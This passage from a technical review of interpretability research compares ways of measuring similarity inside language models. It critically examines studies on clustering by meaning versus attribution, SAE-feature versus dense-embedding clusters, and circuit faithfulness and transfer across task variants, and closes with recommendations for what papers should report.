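*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* groups 500 answers to the same question rather than different inputs, and it doesn't compare two measures of the same network's activity. A language model processes the question before it produces any answer, so the activity on the question's tokens is identical for all 500. Sign patterns, cosines or dictionary features measured on those tokens would put every answer in one group. The attribution vectors differ only because the gradient depends on the words of the answer.

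The researchers clustered the answers by meaning alone and by attribution alone, using k-means, and then checked each clustering against both sets of vectors. They used the silhouette score, which is high when items are closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest one. Clusters that were clean in one set of vectors could be poor in the other. They then developed a method that uses both, by minimising

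H + β[γD_m + (1 − γ)D_a]

Here D_m and D_a are the clusters' average spread in meaning and in attribution, and H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which is higher when there are more clusters. A larger β allows more clusters, and γ sets the weight given to meaning. The next table shows results for β = 1 and γ = 0.5, with k-means set to about the same entropy as the joint method.

| Clusters from | Entropy | Spread in meaning | Spread in attribution |
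|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 1.83 | 0.13 | 42.07 |
| Attribution | 1.83 | 0.18 | 29.48 |
| Both | 1.87 | 0.18 | 9.15 |

The last row looks too good, because clusters chosen only for attribution have three times as much spread in attribution as clusters chosen partly for meaning. Another setting in the same results shows that something is wrong with the comparison. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the joint method put nearly all the answers to a question in one cluster, and the spread in attribution was 18.85. Dividing that cluster can't increase the average distance to the clusters' medians, and measuring from their means, as k-means does, can at most double it. K-means should therefore score at most about 37.7, but it scored 45.08 with clusters from attribution and 51.40 with clusters from meaning. The k-means rows must use a different weighting or scale.

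The joint method had the lowest combined spread in 94% of settings, but this claim depends on the same comparison. Some advantage was also expected, because the method minimises combined spread. On another model, Gemma 3 4B, k-means on attribution alone came within about 25% of the joint method's score in all nine settings and beat it in four.

We can still compare the k-means rows with each other, and they show more agreement than the paper's title suggests. Going from an entropy of about 0.6 (roughly two clusters) to about 2.4 (roughly eleven) has these effects:

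| Clusters from | Fall in spread in meaning | Fall in spread in attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 47% | 25% |
| Attribution | 27% | 45% |

Clustering the answers by one measure reduces the spread in the other measure more than half as much as clustering by that other measure directly. Dividing 500 answers at random would reduce the spread by only about 2%. Meaning and attribution therefore overlap substantially here, though some of the overlap may come from wording, since answers that use the same words tend to have similar meaning vectors and similar gradients.

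When the researchers asked a model who sang "If God Was One of Us", the joint method first divided the answers into three clusters that differed in style. A person sorting them by hand would probably have started with the singers' names. Answers in one cluster put the song title in bold and named a solo singer, those in another described a band at length, and those in the third named a singer without the bold type. The singers varied widely within each cluster, and the model invented many of them. Clusters for particular kinds of singer appeared only when the researchers allowed more clusters.

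### The steering test

The researchers also tested whether the clusters' attribution vectors identify features that affect the answers. They took the most central answer in each cluster and found the five or ten features with the largest attribution scores for it. They then scaled those features' activations on the question's tokens. For features that favoured the answer, the scaling ranged from removal to doubling. If the cluster's answers depend on these features, the model's scores for those answers should rise when the features are turned up and fall when they are turned down.

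They ran the same test with the central answers of clusters from meaning alone, and with a random answer from each joint cluster. The results for β = 1 and γ = 0.5 are typical:

| Features taken from | Correlation of strength and effect | Score change, turned down fully | Score change, turned up fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central answer, joint cluster | 0.32 | −1.80 | 0.63 |
| Random answer, joint cluster | 0.14 | −1.13 | 0.20 |
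| Central answer, meaning-only cluster | −0.02 | −0.38 | −0.51 |

Across all nine settings, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 for the joint clusters' central answers and from −0.13 to 0.05 for the meaning-only clusters. In the meaning-only case shown here, the scores fell whether the features were increased or decreased, as if the intervention had simply disturbed the model. This is reasonable evidence that answers with similar meanings don't reliably depend on the same features.

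The test is weaker evidence for the joint clusters, because the method grouped their features partly by the similarity of their attribution vectors. If the gradients correctly estimate that one feature supports an answer, the other features in its cluster will support that answer too. The test therefore mainly confirms that the gradients correctly predict the effect of changing the features. The researchers didn't test clusters based on attribution alone, which might have done just as well, so we can't tell whether adding meaning helped.

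The results also varied by model and dataset. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the smaller Qwen3-4B gave correlations of 0.31 to 0.52 for joint clusters and close to zero for meaning-only clusters. But a random answer from a joint cluster did as well as the central one. For Qwen3-8B, the model in the main experiment, all MMLU correlations were between −0.04 and 0.10, whichever clusters the features came from. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* calls this result less decisive. The contrast between meaning and attribution in the main experiment may therefore be specific to short answers to ambiguous questions.

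### Content and style

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* found the most striking difference between two groupings, but it also had the fewest controls of the studies. It clustered 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset in two ways. One clustering used vectors from a text-embedding model, called dense embeddings because most of their entries aren't zero. The other used SAE features, based on which ones were active anywhere in each solution. Before clustering by features, the researchers kept only the 500 features whose descriptions were closest to "step by step reasoning".

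The dense embeddings sorted the solutions by what the problem was about, and the features sorted them by how the solution was written.

| Vectors | Cluster | Accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense embedding | Time, distance and speed | 0.417 | −16.0 |
| Dense embedding | Costs, purchases and change | 0.938 | −45.9 |
| Dense embedding | Counting objects | 0.981 | −22.4 |
| SAE features | Steps marked with "First" and "Then" | 0.753 | −2.36 |
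| SAE features | Reasoning linked by "so" and "since" | 0.548 | −4.22 |
| SAE features | Direct calculation | 0.731 | −4.26 |

To measure accuracy, the researchers gave a language model only the descriptions of the three clusters and asked it to assign each solution to one. A cluster's score is the share of its solutions that the model assigned correctly, and random assignment would score about a third. The content clusters averaged 0.78 and the style clusters 0.68, so both kinds are recognisable, but the lowest-scoring cluster is a content cluster.

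Tightness compares how strongly a cluster's members link to texts outside the cluster with the same figure for a random sample of texts. More negative numbers mean a tighter cluster. The researchers measured tightness for both sets of clusters using the dense embeddings, which favours clusters made from dense embeddings. They wanted to know whether the features had found groups that the dense embeddings miss, not which set of clusters was better. The style clusters scored −2 to −4, only slightly tighter than random samples, which suggests that the features had mostly found such groups. Nobody measured how tight the content clusters are in terms of features. The paper gives no ARI or AMI for the two clusterings, although a count of how many solutions fall in each combination of clusters would be enough to compute both.

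It would be a mistake to put the gap down to the measure of similarity, because almost everything else changed too:

- The dense vectors came from an OpenAI embedding model, and the features from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B.
- The embedding model gave one vector per text, while the researchers combined the features by taking each one's highest value over all tokens.
- They discarded the strengths of the features and compared what was left with the Jaccard index.
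- They kept fewer than 1% of the SAE's 65,536 features, choosing the ones that seemed to concern reasoning.

The last of these could produce the result by itself, because clusters built only from style features can hardly be about anything else. The researchers also tried to focus an embedding model on style, using one that accepts instructions and telling it to represent the solutions' reasoning style. It still grouped the solutions by content, with tightness scores of −15.0 to −40.1. But an instruction is a much weaker filter than deleting 99% of the features, and this test used yet another model.

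Their test on artificial data is more convincing evidence of what the filter can do. They used 960 news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they concerned the past or the future. Choosing suitable features let them recover each property more precisely than the embedding models did, which kept returning the topic. The embedding models' bias toward topic also appeared in text searches. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the dense embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while the features returned a text that was itself repeating.

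The topic of a text may dominate a dense vector, as the easy property did in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. A fair test would use Llama's own activation vectors from layer 50 and cluster the solutions three times: by the cosines of those vectors, by all the SAE features, and by the filtered features. If only the third clustering differed, the difference would come from the filter rather than the SAE dictionary.

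The study also differed from the others in that it aimed to sort texts and used Llama only to read them. The style clusters show that Llama's features can distinguish ways of writing a solution, but not that Llama treats solutions in the same cluster alike when it solves a problem itself.

### Pairs that nobody has scored

None of these studies applies all four measures to the same inputs and the same layer. The evidence is incomplete for each of the six possible pairs of measures.

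| Pair | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sign patterns and directions | Black and colleagues clustered GPT-2 small's inputs by sign pattern and by activation vector | any score of agreement |
| Sign patterns and attribution | none in these studies | the whole comparison |
| Sign patterns and dictionary features | none in these studies | the whole comparison |
| Directions and attribution | Schoenegger and Roth compared final-layer vectors with weight gradients | attribution to internal parts, in the same layer |
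| Directions and dictionary features | Li and colleagues compared co-firing with feature directions; *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* compared dense embeddings with features | groups of inputs, with both measures from one model |
| Attribution and dictionary features | Marks and colleagues clustered contexts by feature activations and by feature effects | any score of agreement, and a single layer |

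The published comparisons cover sign patterns least, and none reports how well they agree with any of the other three measures on a trained language model. The best evidence of disagreement is between directions and weight gradients. But weight gradients are only one form of attribution, and in the small network they gave different groups from activation times gradient, another form.

Attribution and dictionary features may be the easiest pair to compare, because Marks and colleagues have already clustered the same contexts by each, using the same algorithm. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) or adjusted mutual information (AMI) could measure how well the two sets of labels agree, and how well each clustering agrees with a repeat run of itself. This would require no new model or dictionary.

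GPT-2 small would be a natural model for comparing the other pairs of measures, because Black and colleagues have already clustered its sign patterns and activation vectors, and other groups have trained SAEs on GPT-2. Forward passes on a few thousand inputs would give the sign patterns, activation vectors and active features for one layer, and a backward pass for each input would give the attribution vectors.

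## Testing whether a claim about a model's concepts survives

Suppose someone runs the missing comparisons and two measures disagree. The disagreement may or may not count against a claim about the model's concepts, depending on what the claim means. "The model has a concept of a dog" can mean at least four things.

| What the claim asserts | What supports it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
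| The layer contains information about dogs | A decoder recognises dogs in new photographs, and does clearly worse on an untrained network | Strictly, only proof that photographs with and without dogs give the same activations |
| The model treats photographs of dogs alike | A stated measure groups them together, and still does so with new seeds and inputs | Repeat runs of that measure separate them or, if the claim names no measure, any of the four measures does |
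| The model uses one mechanism for them | A circuit found on some of the photographs works on the rest | Circuits found on two sets of dog photographs each fail on the other set |
| A list of the model's concepts is complete | The listed concepts account for the model's behaviour on a wide range of inputs | A concept that affects the output and isn't on the list |

(As before, a circuit is a set of parts or connections that can reproduce a behaviour on its own.)

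Disagreement between measures can't refute a claim that information is present. If cosines sort texts by topic and dictionary features sort them by style, the layer contains information about both. In the small network, neuron 1's activation minus neuron 2's is positive for A and C and negative for B and D. The sign of this difference therefore indicates whether x1 is larger than x2, although neuron 1 never affects the output.

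Failing to decode information from a network is also weak evidence that the information is missing. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so the information is there at each step but no simple decoder can read it. The method is too slow for most practical uses, and a trained network is unlikely to work this way.

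A claim that a model treats inputs alike needs to name the measure of similarity. For example, the network treats A and C alike when they are compared by direction, but not when they are compared by sign pattern or attribution. For claims about behaviour, attribution should count the most. Claims about mechanism also need attribution, and usually an intervention. A claim to have found all of a model's concepts is the hardest to establish, partly because SAEs trained with different seeds find different features.

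In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by the evidence they need, using a model's refusals of harmful requests as their example. If a layer's activations predict refusals, we can decode refusal from that layer, but we don't know that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, we know the effect of that change on the tested prompts, but not whether we have found the refusal mechanism or whether the change would work on new kinds of prompt. What would have made the model refuse one particular prompt is a further question, and the answer holds only for that prompt.

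By this standard, sign patterns, cosines and dictionary features provide only associations. Gradient attribution comes closer to a causal claim because it estimates the effect of an intervention, but researchers still have to carry out the intervention to check the estimate. Lampinen and colleagues use a working test that combines both kinds of evidence. They count a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the information from it and changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way.

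### Reading a disagreement

When two measures disagree about a pair of inputs, the combination suggests a reason, and each reason suggests a check.

| Alike by | Different by | Likely reason | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Attribution | The inputs share content that the network puts to different uses, or doesn't use | Remove the shared part and compare the effects on the outputs |
| Attribution | Direction | The inputs differ in ways that the output ignores | Swap the part that differs; the outputs should hardly change |
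| Features | Sign patterns | The same features are on at different strengths, or the dictionary is too coarse | Compare strengths and reconstruction errors, then try a larger dictionary |
| Sign patterns | Direction | The network applies the same rule to different content | Make the same small change to both inputs and compare the responses |
| Direction | Features | A specific feature has absorbed a general one, or a feature has split | Measure how much of the general feature's direction each activation vector contains |
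| Attribution | Sign patterns | The neurons that differ hardly affect the output | Remove those neurons |

A and B illustrate the fourth row. They have the same sign pattern but a cosine of only 0.47, and raising x2 by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01 for both.

For the third row, suppose the small network's dictionary had only the entries (4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 0). A and C would then have the same active feature, at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but different sign patterns. The dictionary would reconstruct A perfectly, but it would reconstruct C as (4, 1, 0) instead of (4, 1, 2), a squared error of 4. Both explanations in the table are partly right here. Doubling A to get C switches neuron 3 on, and neither dictionary entry can represent that change.

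These readings are only hypotheses, and more than one can apply. A pair can also disagree because one grouping is unstable, so it makes sense to check the noise ceiling before looking for a deeper reason.

### What an intervention can settle

The effect of an intervention is the output after we change an internal value minus the output before. Marks and colleagues write it as

effect = m(x, with part a set to a new value) − m(x)

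where m is the chosen output.

A and C point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.90, but their attribution vectors have a cosine of only 0.45. Setting neuron 1 to zero changes none of the four outputs, but it lowers the cosine between A and C to 0.45, the same as for their attribution vectors. This is enough to reject the grouping {A, C} and {B, D} as an account of what drives the output, but not as a description of what the layer contains.

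Removing neuron 3 is less decisive.

| Input | Output | Output without neuron 3 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 1/3 |

Suppose an input counts as using neuron 3 if removing the neuron reduces the output by more than a set fraction. With a threshold below one third, C and D both use it, which gives the sign-pattern groups. With a threshold between one third and two thirds, only C uses it, which gives the attribution groups. If we instead measure the absolute drop in output, it is 2 for both C and D, which gives the sign-pattern groups again.

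The result also depends on the replacement value. Setting neuron 3 to its average activation of 1, instead of zero, raises the outputs for A and B by 1 and lowers those for C and D by 1. A's output triples, the largest relative change of all, even though neuron 3 was originally off for A. Researchers have to choose what counts as using a neuron, because experiments can't determine it.

Real networks add further difficulties, and redundancy is probably the most common. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed three connections from GPT-2 while it did indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Removing any one connection left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two cut it to about 31%, and removing all three did no further damage. A researcher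 who removed connections one at a time would have dismissed all three as unimportant, much as with the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel.

The result is also puzzling because the three connections form a single chain from input to output, so cutting one should break the chain as thoroughly as cutting two. Presumably the model can route around one missing connection but not two.

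Another difficulty is deciding how much of the model to leave intact when testing a circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared two tests in five Pythia models. The strict test keeps only the selected connections. The other, which they say is the usual practice, keeps every outgoing connection of any part with at least one selected connection. The same core of connections had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 in the strict test and 0.51 to 0.99 in the usual one. In the largest model, the difference was 0.85, so most of the accuracy in the usual test came from connections outside the circuit.

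Interventions also can't show that a list of concepts is complete. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers choose what to intervene on with tools such as regression, principal component analysis and clustering, which favour whatever accounts for the most variance. Each chosen concept may affect behaviour while others remain undiscovered. A strong intervention on one part can also overwhelm the rest, making that part look like the only cause. They suggest describing the system's behaviour as fully as possible and looking for parts of it that the known concepts don't explain. This works for a small network with two outputs, but is much harder for a language model.

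### A worked case: "one circuit carries out this task"

Claims about circuits are claims about mechanism, and the usual test is faithfulness. Marks and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m(full) is the intact model's average output, m(circuit) is the average output with everything outside the circuit replaced, and m(empty) is the average output with everything replaced. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

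If we treat neuron 2 as a circuit in the small network and use zero as the replacement, its faithfulness is 1 for A and B, two thirds for D and one third for C. Anyone who tested it only on A and B would report a perfect circuit. Researchers sometimes use the term "interpretability illusion" for an explanation that looks right on one dataset but fails on another.

Most methods for finding circuits score every connection on every example, average the scores and keep the highest-ranked connections, so they return one circuit whatever the data contain. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested what happens when a dataset contains two tasks. The researchers used indirect object identification, two-number addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list) and entity binding (reading which object is in which box, then answering a question about one box).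 The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though not every model could do every task. Each circuit contained the 5% of the model's connections that ranked highest by integrated gradients.

These are the faithfulness scores for addition and entity binding in Llama:

| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
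| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative score means that the circuit does worse than replacing everything. Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both and seems to combine the two. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

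The same thing happened, to varying degrees, in all ten combinations of model and task pair. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. With a cruder attribution method that uses a single gradient, the pattern held in seven of nine combinations. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively captured only addition. Mixing doesn't always leave the faithfulness score unaffected, but it can, so a high score is not evidence of a single mechanism.

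#### Variants of the same task

The researchers also asked whether this happens within one task. They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, changing the difficulty, the wording or the kind of words used. For example, they replaced the names in indirect object identification with "Person X" and "Person Y". For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 others and on the other variants that differed in the same respect.

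A circuit from variant i fails on variant j if it is less faithful there than j's own circuit by more than a noise floor. To set the floor, the researchers resampled each variant's test prompts twice, recorded the difference between the two scores, and repeated this 2,000 times. They then took the 95th percentile of these differences for each variant and used the higher value as the floor.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
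|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. But 101 of the 136 come from entity binding, and many of those share circuits. In each of two models, 28 pairs come from only eight circuits, one for each list position that the prompt can ask about. In the other three tasks, 15 pairs transferred both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way.

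The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret because the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other, or the two may partly overlap. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list of eight scored 0.27 on questions about the last object, while the circuit for the last object scored 0.93 on those questions. The circuit for the last object did transfer to questions about the first.

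Under this criterion, a circuit also fails only if its score is too low. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight scored 1.98 on lists of two, which counts as a successful transfer even though its preference for the right answer was about twice as strong as the full model's. Some of the successful transfers therefore don't match the full model well.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. Three of them compare names with letters, one in each of the three models. Removing connections directly in GPT-2, instead of estimating their effects from gradients, gave a similar result. The names circuit scored 0.62 on letters, compared with 0.90 for the letters circuit, and the letters circuit scored 0.65 on names, compared with 0.94 for the names circuit.

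The other four pairs are less consistent. One, in Llama, compares three-person sentences with sentences that contain an extra clause. The other three compare the last position in a list with an earlier one. In three of the seven pairs, one of the two shortfalls exceeds the noise floor by two percentage points or less.

#### Clusters against random splits

Because a dataset may contain several mechanisms, the researchers first grouped the examples by their attribution vectors, then found a circuit for each group. For each example, they kept the smallest set of connections that held 99% of the total attribution. They turned this set into an on/off list of connections, reduced the list to 20 numbers and grouped the examples with k-means. As a control, they split the same examples at random into groups of the same sizes.

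On datasets that mixed whole tasks, every cluster in all three models contained examples of only one task. In GPT-2, for instance, circuits from the sequence-completion clusters worked on sequence completion but scored near zero on almost all the name prompts, while circuits from random splits worked moderately well on everything. This test is rather easy because the tasks look nothing alike, so clustering by wording would probably have separated them too.

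The results were weaker within a task. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the clusters mostly separated the two variants. All the indirect-object examples and 87–99% of the entity-binding examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. But when the researchers tested the clusters' circuits, only four of the seven pairs showed a clear boundary, with different circuits working for different variants. One more pair showed a weaker boundary. Random splits showed a boundary in two pairs. For the remaining pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

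The researchers also had to tell the algorithm how many variants there were. When they used a standard statistic to set the number of clusters, they typically got about ten where there were two or three variants. They describe the clusters as hypotheses, which seems right. For our purposes, a second measure would have been the more useful control. If clustering by cosines or dictionary features had produced the same boundaries, we would have learned little about attribution in particular.

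### Different circuits, same behaviour

The overlap between two circuits' connections is a poor guide to whether the circuits transfer. In the experiment with task variants, the median Jaccard index, which measures this overlap, was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had an index of 0.58, so 0.58 is roughly the noise ceiling.

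Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this problem with a task in which the model has to copy the word that followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a control, and found 75 circuits in five models. The circuits looked specialised, since those found on the same band shared slightly more connections than those found on different bands, and in four of the five models the circuits for rarer words were larger.

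To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. If the added connections were specialized for their own band, they should have helped mainly that band. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the connections' own band. Repeated runs on the same band sometimes gave circuits that shared as little as 21% of their connections but were interchangeable in accuracy. The researchers call this pattern "phantom specialization".

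A failure to find a difference is convincing only if the method can detect differences that exist. To check this, the method was applied to small models trained on an artificial task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six models, removing parts directly had confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. In these models, the method did find circuits that differed in what they did.

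Another test transplanted the model's internal state at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In all but the smallest model, the answer followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time, and the success rates for transplants between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, if that state already contains the answer, the test mainly shows that later layers read it the same way across bands.

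The small advantage for a connection's own band was statistically significant when the removed activations were replaced with those from a corrupted prompt, but not when they were replaced with zeros or averages. The paper concludes that the replacement method caused the advantage. But in the three largest models, the gap was larger with averages than with the corrupted prompt, only more variable. Zeros almost entirely stopped those models from working, so that test couldn't have shown much. I would not rule out a slight specialisation, though it can't be a large part of how these models copy words.

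After finding one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, Chen and colleagues searched for a different one by penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each had 100% accuracy with everything else set to zero. They shared 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Random sets of those sizes would share only about 46, although Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance.

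They argue that such alternatives are inevitable in large models, because there are so many possible subsets of connections that different ones add up to nearly the same result. A close match is good enough whenever the model prefers the right answer by some margin.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that the task has no indispensable core, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Twenty circuits found this way shared 11 connections, while 20 random sets of the same size would almost certainly have shared none. Those 11 connections alone gave over 90% accuracy, and the chain of three described earlier gave 86.7%. When the researchers banned all three, the search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task. It succeeded only after they split the task in two by the order in which the names appear. So the task can be done without any one of the three connections, but together they look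 a lot like a core for the task as originally defined.

The number of alternatives also depends on how much of the model's output a circuit has to reproduce. Many circuits can pass an easy test such as choosing between two names. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06 when the circuits only had to get the task right, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

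Both studies cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who listed every possible explanation of some very small networks and found many circuits that made no errors, and often several valid interpretations of the same circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who showed that the best-known circuit for indirect object identification can fail on ordinary inputs.

This makes the transfer failures harder to interpret. If many circuits can carry out a task, a search on one variant returns one circuit that is sufficient for that variant. That circuit may fail on another variant because the search left out connections that both variants normally use, rather than because the model has two mechanisms. Finding several circuits for each variant and checking whether any of them transfers would help tell these cases apart.

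The claim fails for almost every task anyone has checked if "one circuit" means a unique set of connections. If it means that the model handles all examples the same way, the claim is well supported for sequence completion, doubtful for names and letters, and undecided for most of the variants in between.

### Concepts for a purpose

All this assumes that a model has a definite set of concepts, which some measures find better than others. Another view is that a concept is always relative to a purpose, so measures can disagree without any of them being wrong. Joshi and colleagues describe a version of this view in which researchers judge an interpretation by how useful it is for a task, rather than by whether it finds a fixed set of concepts.

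Their own position resembles it in one respect, since they argue that what we can learn about a model depends on what we can do to it. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows the appeal of judging features by how well they serve a purpose. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it mostly learned to detect gender. They found a circuit of 67 features, read examples to judge which were relevant to profession, and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while accuracy for gender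 fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. An SAE trained with another seed might have divided gender into quite different features, but that wouldn't have mattered, because the test was whether the classifier stopped relying on gender.

The same experiment would be poor evidence that the model has 55 concepts related to gender. Specifying a purpose makes a claim easier to test, because it fixes the relevant output, inputs and kind of intervention, but it also limits the claim to that purpose. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that a method's success on one benchmark doesn't show when it will work elsewhere.

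This view does remove some disagreements. If someone wants to know what information a layer makes available to a new classifier, directions are a sensible measure, and it doesn't matter that attribution produces different groups. But researchers have to choose the measure before they see the results. Otherwise, they can try all four and then find a purpose for whichever one gave the nicest clusters.

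### What a paper should report

Most of the checks in this section are cheap compared with training a model or a dictionary. A paper that makes a claim about a model's concepts should report:

- what the claim asserts (presence, likeness, a single mechanism or completeness), and for which inputs, layer and output;
- the measure of similarity and the choices behind it, such as centring, dictionary size, baseline and thresholds;
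- the agreement with at least one measure of a different kind, along with the level expected by chance and the noise ceiling;
- the results of an intervention, including what replaced the removed parts, which connections stayed intact, and what happened when several parts were removed together;
- a test on inputs that differ from those used to find the groups or circuits;
- the results of repeated runs, and of a control such as random splits or an untrained network.
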